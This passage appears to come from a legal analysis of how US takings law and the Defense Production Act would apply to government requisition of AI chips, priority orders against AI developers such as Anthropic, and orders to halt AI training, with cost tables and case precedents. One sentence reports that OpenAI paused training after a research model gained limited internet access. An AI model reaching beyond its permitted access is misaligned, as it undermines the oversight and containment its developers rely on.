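Officials meant to cut off the paper company's water, and they specifically told Allegheny to break its contract with Omnia. The paper company won because the government took something it already owned, a right to the water that New York law treated as real estate. Omnia had only a contract for steel that hadn't been made yet.

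A buyer can recover compensation if the government takes over its contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), which concerned a ship under construction, the Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer compensation because it had taken the buyer's place in the shipbuilding contract, with the benefit of what the buyer had already paid. If officials told a cloud company to treat the government as its customer under an existing contract, on the same terms, the displaced customer could rely on this case.

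Three kinds of claimant are likely after a seizure of AI chips:

| Claimant | Closest precedent | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | International Paper if it leases identified machines. Omnia if the provider can supply the computing from any machine | Compensation for a real lease, probably nothing for a quantity of computing hours |
| Chip lessor, such as a finance company that owns chips and leases them to a cloud company | General Motors' landlord | Little loss while the cloud company keeps paying. A claim for damage to the chips, or for the rent if the lease lets the cloud company stop paying |
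| API customer, which pays a developer to run requests on its model | Omnia | Almost certainly nothing from the government |

A customer whose software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) is in an even weaker position than Omnia, which had at least bought part of one factory's output. The customer might not recover damages from the developer either. Sutherland cited an English case in which the government requisitioned wheat that a merchant had sold but not yet delivered. The buyer couldn't get damages from the merchant, who was unable to deliver through no fault of his own.

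The owner of the chips could profit from a requisition. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that in November 2026 the median price of the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 for customers who reserved it in advance. Suppose a cloud company had sold its B300 hours in advance for $5.02 and the government then requisitioned them. Under *Omnia*, the company would no longer have to serve its customers and could ask for the current market rate. But if a customer had a true lease, the gain would belong to the customer, because under *Petty Motor* a tenant receives the difference between the value of its lease and the agreed rent.

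### Scarcity and the government's own demand

An owner can normally claim the market price even when scarcity has made it very high. The government requisitioned coal from the New River Collieries Company under the Lever Act, a First World War law. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to the price it could have obtained by exporting the coal, which was higher than the domestic price. Because there was a clear market price, the Court held that evidence of production costs plus a reasonable profit was irrelevant.

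A chip owner could therefore claim the current rent in a shortage even if it had bought its chips cheaply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, lists Nvidia's H100 chip as sold out from February through April 2026 in the price history of its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The firm also launched a public index of one-year H100 rents with *The Great GPU Shortage*.

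The coal company had the right to export its coal, a condition that a chip owner might not meet. A Chinese company might offer more for the chips than any American customer, but an owner that lacked the government license required for the deal could hardly claim that price.

Under the tugboat case, *United States v. Cors* (1949), the owner can't recover the part of the price that comes from the government's own demand. A lawful price ceiling usually limits compensation too. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the government had requisitioned pepper during the war, and the owner wanted more than the ceiling price because it had been holding the pepper to sell after price controls ended. The Court awarded the ceiling price. If Congress capped chip rents during an emergency and the government then requisitioned chips, the cap would probably determine the compensation.

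Judges in public works cases follow a related rule, the project-influence rule, and ignore any rise or fall in value caused by the project for which the government takes the property. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land in California to move a railway out of the way of a new reservoir. Owners whose land had probably been part of the plan from the start could not claim the increase in value that the plan caused.

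Suppose B200 chips rent for $8 an hour on Monday. On Tuesday the president announces a plan to requisition 100,000 of them, and by Friday, when officials arrive, the rent is $12. A court would probably award close to $8. If the announcement had instead scared customers away and lowered the rent to $5, the owner could still ask for about $8.

Compensation is harder to set when the emergency itself raises the price. A large cyberattack might lead banks and power companies to rent chips for their own defense at the same time as the government. The owner could keep the part of the increase that private buyers caused but not the part that the government caused, and both sides would need economists to guess the size of each.

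Price indexes would be useful evidence in a dispute over compensation, but they may understate a sudden rise in prices. SemiAnalysis, for example, rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. That rule makes sense in normal times, but in an emergency it could keep a real increase out of the index for a while, and the government could cite the index to argue for lower compensation.

### Ninety days of 100,000 chips

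Suppose the government requisitions a data center with 100,000 B200 chips for 90 days, and the owner normally rents the chips to customers. At 24 hours a day, that is 216 million chip-hours. Sarı found a median on-demand price of $7.99 an hour for a B200 in November 2026, which gives a rent of about $1.73 billion.

The government would say that nobody pays the hourly price for 100,000 chips. If the B200 had the B300's reservation discount of about 46 percent, the rate would be roughly $4.30 an hour and the rent $929 million. That estimate is rough, because the B300's two medians come from different groups of providers. The government could add that advertised prices are often higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction figure with an advertised H100 median of $3.53 in mid-October.

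The owner might reply that a large group of connected chips is worth more than the same number spread across many sellers, because a developer can use it to train a very large model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 per chip per hour as Anthropic returned chips. Even at the lower rate, the rent for 90 days would be almost $2.4 billion.

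An owner that used the chips to run its own models could also claim rent, whatever its revenue had been. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, fell. A developer whose revenue per token had fallen might therefore be better off claiming rent than lost sales.

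The table below uses the on-demand price for the owner's claim and the estimated reserved price for the government's answer. The interest rate comes from *Kimball Laundry*, and the remaining figures are assumptions.

| Item, in millions of dollars | Owner's claim | Government's answer | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for 216 million chip-hours | 1,726 | 929 | Which market price applies |
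| Electricity that the government pays for directly | −26 | −26 | Little, since the bills are available |
| Moving data and customers out and back | 30 | 30 | Whether a tenant would have made the government cover it |
| Lost customers | 100 | 0 | Whether they had anywhere else to go, and whether the rent already includes their value |
| Subtotal | 1,830 | 933 | |
| Three years' simple interest at 6 percent | 329 | 168 | The rate and the starting date |
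| Total | 2,159 | 1,101 | |

The electricity figure assumes that the site draws 200 megawatts and that power costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Cloud prices normally include power, so the owner would be paid for it twice if the government covered the bills and their cost wasn't deducted from the compensation. The same applies to any staff wages the government took over.

Copying files costs less than moving 93,000 square feet of car parts, so moving costs would be a much smaller share of a compute claim than they were for General Motors, whose moving bill exceeded the jury's whole award. Restarting work on unfamiliar machines would be the expensive part. The owner would also have to separate its own costs from its tenants', since a tenant with a real lease could make its own claim.

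The $100 million for lost customers is the weakest item. The owner would have to show that its customer relationships earned it that much in 90 days beyond a normal return on the chips. It would also have to avoid claiming the same value twice. Sarı found that on-demand prices for the H200, another Nvidia chip, ranged from $2.09 an hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Some of that gap may reflect differences in equipment and service, but customers may also pay more for a company they trust. If the owner claimed rent at its own high prices, the government could argue that the rent already covered the owner's goodwill.

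In the laundry case, the U.S. Supreme Court approved interest at 6 percent, though a court today might choose a different rate. Interest on each year's rent ran from the start of that year, and the company failed to get interest on the whole award from the first day. The starting date makes little difference for a 90-day seizure, but a long wait for a judgment could add a lot of interest. If the owner waited eight years, as the Pewee Coal Company did for its mine, simple interest on its claim would come to about $878 million.

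Courts would probably not compensate the owner for a rival's head start or for finishing a model three months late, because they would treat those as indirect losses.

### Renting or buying

The government could also buy the machines. IntuitionLabs cited an estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, so the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion to $6.25 billion. Renting the chips on demand for 90 days would cost 28 to 35 percent of that. Total rent would equal the purchase price after about nine to eleven months at the on-demand rate, or 16 to 20 months at the estimated reserved rate.

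The servers would also need a building with power and cooling. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure is far too low to include the chips. If it covers the building and its equipment, a 200-megawatt site would cost $540 million at SpaceX's rate and about $2.2 billion at the benchmark, bringing the whole purchase to between $5.5 billion and $8.4 billion.

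For an emergency that might last three months, a requisition would be faster than construction, and renting looks much cheaper than buying if resale is ignored. If the government bought the servers for $5.6 billion and sold them 90 days later for 80 percent of the price, it would lose about $1.1 billion. That is more than the $933 million (before interest) in the government's answer, but far less than the $1.83 billion in the owner's claim.

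The government could requisition the servers permanently, pay their market value, and resell them after the emergency. The owner would have a much weaker claim for moving costs or lost customers, because courts generally exclude both from compensation for permanent takings. The owner would have the money to buy replacements but might struggle to find them. In early November 2026, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15 percent of B200 rental listings.

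## The 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to sell to the government and serve it before other customers, without seizing the company or its machines. In February 2026, the Secretary of Defense threatened to use this power against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company would not drop two limits on military use. He never issued the order, so no court has decided whether it would have been lawful or what the government would have owed.

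### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

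The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

Amodei refused. President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Rozenshtein had already noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was calling Anthropic a danger to the supply chain while suggesting that the military needed its technology badly enough to compel a sale.

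Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. But on September 25, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national security work.

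On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

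The blacklisting probably cost the government less than a compelled sale would have. The government must pay for what it orders a company to sell, but it does not take property when it stops buying, because a company generally has no property right in a customer's future business.

### How a priority order works

A priority order is a government contract with a rating attached. The company must accept it and must postpone unrated or lower-rated orders if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It must also attach the rating to its own orders for whatever it needs to do the job, which puts its suppliers under the same obligation. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority orders to buy software and IT services.

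Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order in some circumstances, unless the department directs otherwise. It can refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item ordered, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A developer could use the last of these rules to protect a cluster of chips on which it trains only its own models. But if it had rented out a fifth of the cluster during those two years, it would have to accept priority orders for up to that share.

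The Act forbids the company to charge more for a rated order, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. It does not set a price, and the government can't dictate a low one, because the Act does not authorize price controls unless Congress separately approves them. In practice, the two sides negotiate, starting from the company's ordinary prices.

Customers whose work the company postpones to comply with an order usually cannot recover damages. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had pressed manufacturers to put Vietnam War orders first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned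 the award in 1976 and held that section 707 could cover compliance with informal government requests as well as formal orders.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act can shield a company from liability for complying with a government order, but it does not require the government to reimburse the company for a settlement. Hercules and other chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under priority contracts. Veterans later sued them, and the companies settled for $180 million. Two of the companies asked the government to reimburse their shares, but the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), reasoning that the Act offered immunity but not indemnity. If the military compelled a developer to supply a model and the model contributed to a fatal mistake, the developer could raise section 707 as a defense but could not assume that the government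 would cover a settlement.

### An Act with six days left

The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of its powers expire on December 11. Congress has recently renewed it for only a few months at a time. It let the powers lapse on September 30, 2025, and revived them in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap spending law, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026).

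On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap that would last until February or March. It would extend the Act only if they included a clause extending it. A separate House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 but limit the powers that Hegseth threatened to use. The president could use them only during a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. According to CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate companion bill by mid-August.

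The liability shield is one of four sections of the Defense Production Act that do not expire. If the Act's temporary powers lapsed, the government could still use the Selective Service Act's narrower power to place orders for the armed forces. If an official issued a Defense Production Act order anyway and a developer complied, the government might argue, as it did in *Darby*, that it owed nothing for an unauthorized action.

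### The same model or a new one

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of an order to Anthropic would have depended on whether Hegseth demanded Claude as it was, without the contractual ban on certain uses, or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude so that the model would no longer refuse.

For the first demand, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. The regulation that lets a company insist on its regular terms is an obstacle, but the Commerce Department can override it. The government could also rely on the Act's separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

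Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service it sells. It offered no one a version of Claude for autonomous weapons, so the government would be demanding a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk." He thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

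The retraining demand would be much harder to defend. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the government can make a company accept an order for something it does not normally make. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Courts have recently been skeptical when agencies find vast powers in ambiguous statutes.

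Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would start in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. It would also face the new objection that forcing a company to train different values into a model compels speech and violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not settled whether training a model is expression.

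### What a forced sale would cost

A compelled sale can be a taking even though it looks like a contract. During the First World War, the Navy sent the tobacco company Liggett & Myers an order that it had to fill. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that the Navy had taken the tobacco by eminent domain, the power of compulsory purchase, so the company was entitled to interest as part of its compensation. *Horne*, the raisin case, supports the same approach. If the government has already paid a fair price, though, the owner can't collect compensation again.

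If the price is too low, the government owes the difference. Suppose officials order a year's use of a model for $120 million, when a comparable customer would have paid $200 million. The developer could sue for $80 million plus interest. But if it had signed the contract without objecting to the price, the government would argue that the developer had agreed to the deal and could claim only what the contract promised. A developer that accepts should therefore reserve its right to seek more money.

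A threat alone could leave the developer worse off than a formal order. Baker has observed that officials can sometimes get what they want without invoking a legal power, because the power is available. If Anthropic had given in before Hegseth's deadline, it would have had trouble proving that it sold anything under compulsion.

Whether unrestricted Claude is a new product would also affect how much the government owes. If it is the same product, Anthropic's usual price is good evidence of that amount. If it is a new one, there may be no comparable order, and a court would have to estimate its market value. For a retrained model, the developer would want to recover at least its spending on engineers and chips. A court would be less likely to compensate it for losing employees or customers over the military work, since those look like indirect losses.

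Anthropic's main concern was what the military might do with Claude, not money, and no market price measures that concern. Bullock expected the company to comply with any order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. The government would reply that the company could sue for payment later, an argument that failed in the steel seizure case. Anthropic could also raise a First Amendment claim, because paying a fair price does not remedy compelled speech.

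Unlike a seizure, a priority order also requires money at the start, because an agency normally needs appropriated funds before it signs a contract. In late 2026, the stopgap law barred the Pentagon from using its funds to start projects that had no money the year before, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Pentagon could still have bought computing for an existing program, but a new plan to commandeer a billion dollars' worth of chips might have had to wait for Congress.

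### Sending a cloud company's chips to someone else

The government could use a priority order to rent computing for itself from a cloud company, since cloud companies already sell that service. It could also direct computing to a private AI developer without using the allocation power. A developer that held a priority contract for defense work and needed more chips to fulfill it would have to place a priority order with a supplier. A cloud company could refuse the order if the developer provided the same service itself, but the Commerce Department could overrule the refusal.

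Anthropic could lose computing power to such an order. It rents chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Rozenshtein reported that Musk's AI company, xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for half of those chips to run xAI's models on a military project, it would pay SpaceX for the computing, and Anthropic would lose the use of those chips. Section 707 would probably stop Anthropic from recovering damages from SpaceX, although Anthropic might not have to pay for chips it never received. Under *Omnia*, Anthropic would probably have no claim against the government either, unless its contract amounted to a lease of particular machines.

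For larger diversions, the government could use the allocation power, which Baker says it has hardly used since the Korean War. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can make a company set capacity aside for future priority orders, move it from one use to another, or cap how much goes to a particular use. According to CRS, before using any of these powers the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise cause real hardship in the civilian market. But the Act's wording requires those findings only for controlling a material's general distribution among civilians. On that reading, the president would need the findings to ration AI chips nationwide but not to divert one company's data center.

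Who signs the order also matters. Under a 2012 executive order, the Secretary of Commerce holds the allocation power over most industrial goods and services, including computing. The Secretary of Defense can place priority orders but would need Commerce to allocate a data center. If Hegseth had tried to allocate one alone, the government could later have argued that it owed nothing until the right official agreed, as in the case of the army general.

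If the government ordered Anthropic to allocate some of its supply to a rival at a low price, compensation would be a harder question. In *Morrisdale Coal Co. v. United States* (1922), a coal company had obeyed a wartime order to sell some of its coal to other buyers for less than its existing customers had agreed to pay. It sued the government for the difference and lost. Justice Holmes wrote that if the law makes someone hand property to a third party for too little, the remedy is to refuse to obey, "not to sue the lawmaker."

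That would be risky advice for a cloud company facing criminal penalties, and a court today might not follow it. In the cable box and farm access cases, the Supreme Court found takings even though private parties benefited. A cloud company ordered to give a rival exclusive use of its servers at half the market rent could argue that the government had taken the servers. If it won, taxpayers would owe the other half of the rent, even though the rival had used the servers.

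## The closing of gold mines in 1942 and orders to stop AI training

A priority order makes a company work for the government, while a stop order only halts the company's own work, and American courts have rarely made the government pay for stop orders. During the Second World War, the government closed many of the country's gold mines for nearly 33 months, and the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. That decision is the closest precedent for an order to halt AI training. The government would find it harder to avoid paying if it ordered a company to delete a model's weights.

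### Order L-208

By the summer of 1942, American copper mines were short of skilled workers. The military had drafted some, and others had left for better pay in shipyards and aircraft factories. Gold mines still employed experienced underground miners, although the War Production Board, which controlled industrial supplies, had already stopped most of those mines from buying new machinery.

No federal agency could order a civilian to change jobs, so officials tried to get miners to do so indirectly. On October 8, the Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave "nonessential" gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. Owners who disobeyed could go to prison. The order exempted the smallest mines and stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

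The plan failed. Judge Littleton (1956), in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, found that no more than 100 gold miners moved to other mines and stayed for a year. The Board's mining experts had warned that few would go, but the Army pressed for the closure. It had suggested it might release about 4,000 soldiers with mining experience to dig copper, but was reluctant to do so while gold mines were still running.

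The first lawsuit over L-208 failed in 1950. Congress later gave mine owners an extra year to sue, and in 1956 the Court of Claims ruled for six companies. Judge Littleton wrote for the majority that L-208 had little to do with saving equipment, because earlier orders already did that and this one left the owners free to sell their machinery to anyone. He concluded that its only purpose was to stop them from using their mines, and that this was a temporary taking of their right to mine gold.

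Three other companies lost because they could not show that they had enough supplies to keep mining if the order had not been issued. An AI developer would similarly have to prove that it had the chips, electricity and money to continue its training run, because if it lacked any of these, the stop order did not cause its loss.

In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, a dissenting judge on the U.S. Court of Claims thought it nearly impossible to measure and pay for every loss in an all-out war. He would have let Congress decide which losses to compensate.

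### Why it mattered that the owners kept their mines

The government estimated that losing the case could cost it $30 million to $60 million. It won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. Justice Harold Burton (1958) wrote in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines, as it had with the Pewee Coal Company's mine. It did not need the gold either. It wanted people and equipment to move to more important work, and it left the owners and miners to decide whether to cooperate.

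Burton saw no real difference between closing a mine and forbidding the use of scarce equipment inside it. Either would stop production, and a ban on the equipment would not have been a taking. He also wrote that temporary limits on business were insignificant compared with the life and freedom that people lose in war without compensation.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He noted that L-208 was the only order of the war that forced a lawful, productive industry to shut down. The government had obtained everything it wanted from the mines, which was for them to stand idle and discharge their workers. If it had seized them and left them idle, it would have had to pay. Harlan objected to making compensation depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag". (Justice Felix Frankfurter also dissented, but only because he wanted the lower court to decide first whether Congress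 had already promised to pay.)

Harlan's objection applies well to AI training. A government that fears a training run may gain nothing by occupying the data center once the run has stopped, but it would normally have to pay compensation only if it did.

But the government can take property even while the owner keeps possession of it. In October 1941, officials barred owners of raw silk from selling it to anyone except the government and buyers it chose. The silk stayed where it was, but the Court of Claims held that the government had taken it, because the owners were only storing it for the government. A stop order that lets a developer rent its idle chips to anyone resembles the gold mine order, while one that lets it rent them only to the government is closer to the silk case.

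Six weeks after issuing L-208, the Board barred mine owners from selling certain machinery without permission. The Supreme Court still found no taking, so a developer probably could not win compensation just by showing that it needed approval to sell its chips.

### Temporary bans since 1958

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Central Eureka*, and in *Penn Central* it cited the case as an example of a restriction that was not a taking. A developer could still argue that the decision carries less weight in peacetime, because Burton relied heavily on the demands of a war in which the government was regulating almost everything. Harlan pointed out that other wartime rules covered the whole country while L-208 singled out a small group of businesses, and an order addressed to one AI company would be narrower still.

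*First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) improved owners' position in one respect. After a flood destroyed a church's campground, the county temporarily banned building in the canyon. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes property, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if it later withdraws the regulation. If a stop order were a taking, the government would therefore still owe compensation after lifting it 90 days later. But the owner first has to show that there was a taking, and the church never did. When the case went back to California, a state court ruled against the church because the ban protected lives and left it some use of its land.

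An AI developer's easiest way to win would be the total-loss rule in *Lucas*, if it could treat the 90 days as a separate piece of property and claim to have lost all of it. Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried this after a planning agency stopped them from building for 32 months while it worked out how to keep the lake clear. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the property was the land over its whole future, and that it would recover its value once the ban ended. Courts therefore apply the *Penn Central* test to such bans, although Stevens thought they should be especially skeptical of any that last more than a year.

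A delay can do more damage to a training run than to land. The lots at Lake Tahoe were still there after 32 months, and people still wanted to build on them. After the same delay, a half-trained AI model might be worthless because competitors had released several better ones, and the chips would have lost much of their commercial value. A developer's best answer to *Tahoe-Sierra* is that a temporary order can permanently damage property that goes out of date quickly. A court could accept this argument without making a new rule, because economic impact is already a factor in the *Penn Central* test.

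Owners of businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic brought takings claims under these rules, and they usually lost. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* to reject claims from several businesses, including a golf course, because the closures were temporary and protected the public from disease. The New Mexico Supreme Court held in *State v. Wilson* (2021) that reasonable public health limits on businesses could not support a takings claim. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against a Mississippi salon that had to close for seven weeks.

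The Texas Law Review article *Per Se Non-Takings* describes the pandemic rulings as reviving an old emergency exception. The landlords in *Darby* did better partly because the eviction ban forced them to let other people occupy their property. A stop order doesn't force a developer to let anyone occupy its data center, so the closure cases are a closer match.

### What a 90-day freeze would cost

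Suppose the government orders a developer to stop all training for 90 days but lets it keep selling access to its existing models. The developer rents its chips for $1.25 billion a month, the price Bloomberg reported for Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. It will pay $3.75 billion in rent during the freeze.

The remaining figures are assumptions:

- The developer was using 60 percent of the chips for training, at a cost of $2.25 billion over the 90 days. It moves half of those to customer work or sublets them at cost, so it wastes $1.125 billion.
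- Its unfinished model would have been worth $6 billion if completed on time. Three months late, it is worth $4.5 billion.
- Restarting the training run costs $75 million.
- Existing models bring in $3 billion a month, or $9 billion during the freeze.

The total loss is $2.7 billion, but courts applying the *Penn Central* test consider the loss as a share of the property's value, and that share varies enormously depending on what they count as the property.

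| What counts as the property | Loss, in billions of dollars | Compared with | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to train for these 90 days | All of it | Itself | 100% |
| The unfinished model | 1.5 | 6, its value if on time | 25% |
| The cluster | 1.125 | 37.5, the rent for the 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029 | 3% |
| The firm | 2.7 | 400, its assumed value | 0.7% |

The developer might prefer to compare its loss with the $9 billion it earned during the freeze, which would put the loss at 30 percent. *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) is a serious obstacle. Congress had stopped the owner of a Louisiana apartment complex from leaving a low-income housing program for several years. The loss was more than 80 percent when measured by the owner's return during the restriction, but only 18 percent when measured against the whole property. The Federal Circuit used the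 lower figure and found no taking. It added that it knew of no case in which a court had found a regulatory taking when the property lost less than half its value.

On these assumptions, the developer would lose on economic impact unless it persuaded a court to consider the 90 days alone, which *Tahoe-Sierra* rules out for land.

The developer's expectations would not help it much either. The government could point to the developer's own warnings about AI and to an actual pause in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. After that, a competitor could hardly argue that nobody in the industry expected safety to interrupt training.

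But OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, about an eighth as long as the freeze in this example, and it did not cover all of the company's models. OpenAI also decided when to resume. For the developer in the example, 11 days of idle rent would come to about $140 million. Planning for that is quite different from planning for three months without any training and an end date chosen by officials.

A voluntary pause could also reduce a later claim. If a developer had already stopped training for two weeks when the government's order arrived, the order would not have caused losses on days when the developer would have stayed idle anyway. The three gold mining companies that could not have kept operating even without the order lost their claims for a similar reason.

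The last *Penn Central* factor, the character of the government's act, depends on how officials write the order. A rule that halted every training run above a certain size, based on evidence of a shared danger, would look like ordinary safety regulation. If the order stopped one company and let its rivals continue, the company could argue that the government had made it bear a burden the public should share. Its argument would be stronger if officials had recently been in a dispute with it.

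### The training run, the cluster or the firm

The Supreme Court's main guidance on choosing the relevant property concerns land. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family owned two adjoining lots beside a river and wanted to sell one separately, which local rules prohibited. The Court treated the lots as a single property. It considered how state law treated the land, the land's physical features, and whether owning one lot made the other more valuable.

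This approach favors the government when applied to AI. A training run is of little use without the cluster it runs on, and a cluster is worth more to a developer that has researchers and customers. The same chips may train a new model and serve an old one on the same day. A court would probably refuse to treat the training run as separate property just because the government had stopped it.

A developer could have a better case for separating the cluster from the rest of the firm if it had financed the cluster with a separate loan or put it in a separate company with outside investors. The claim could still fail, since the cluster in the example lost only 3 percent of its value.

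If the government seized the cluster, a tenant with the SpaceX contract's 90-day notice period would want to show that its lease was likely to run for years. Under a freeze, the tenant would instead want to show that it had a secure right to only three months of computing, worth $3.75 billion, because the wasted rent would then be 30 percent of the property's value. The government would argue the opposite in each case.

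How the court defines the property matters less for a small company. Suppose a start-up is worth $8 billion, has no revenue, and is training its only model. A 90-day freeze uses up its cash, and its value falls to $2 billion because investors refuse to wait. It has lost 75 percent of its value even if the court treats the whole firm as the property. The government could therefore owe compensation to the start-up and nothing to a much larger company that lost more money under the same order.

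The law on this point may change. *Per Se Non-Takings* reads the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, a dispute over a fee for a building permit, as favorable to owners who divide their property into smaller pieces. If the Court adopted that approach, a total loss of 90 days' training might look more like a taking. But the Court would have to distinguish or overrule *Tahoe-Sierra*, which is still precedent.

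### Property that endangers others

Governments sometimes owe nothing even when they destroy property completely. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court said that a state does not have to pay when it forbids something already prohibited by nuisance law, which protects neighbors and the public from harmful uses of property. The Court gave the example of a nuclear power plant found to stand on an earthquake fault, which the state could make the owner remove without compensation.

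In the 1920s, Virginia went further, using a state law to have infected red cedars near apple orchards cut down. The cedars carried cedar rust, a fungus that mostly didn't hurt them but ruined apples, a major Virginia crop, on nearby trees. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the owners of some ornamental cedars could keep the wood and recover the cost of felling, but received nothing for the trees themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It did not ask whether the cedars were a nuisance, because the state had to let one kind of property be destroyed and could choose to save the more valuable kind.

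The military has its own version of this exception. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the U.S. Army destroyed oil companies' storage depots to keep them from the enemy. The government later paid for the oil and transport equipment but not for the depots. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that it did not have to pay for them. British judges reached the opposite conclusion in the *Burmah Oil* case, which also arose from the wartime destruction of oil installations.

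In his gold mine dissent, Harlan read *Caltex* narrowly, as an extraordinary case about destruction by American forces in a theater of war. On that reading, *Caltex* would cover an order to wipe a model from servers that an enemy army was about to capture, and perhaps from servers that hackers were copying at the time. It would not cover an order based only on a general fear that somebody might steal the model one day.

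### The bump-stock cases

More recent cases concern bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017, a gunman using them killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert. The federal government responded with a rule that classed bump stocks as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in, and many sued for compensation.

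The owners lost at first. In the Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), they accepted that the rule was a valid interpretation of the 1986 ban. The court reasoned that all of their bump stocks were newer than the ban, so they had never had a right to keep devices the ban validly covered. It declined to decide whether public safety alone would have excused the government from paying. Judge Evan Wallach wrote in a separate opinion that he would have decided the case on that ground (Fed Circuit Blog, *Opinions & Orders*, 2021).

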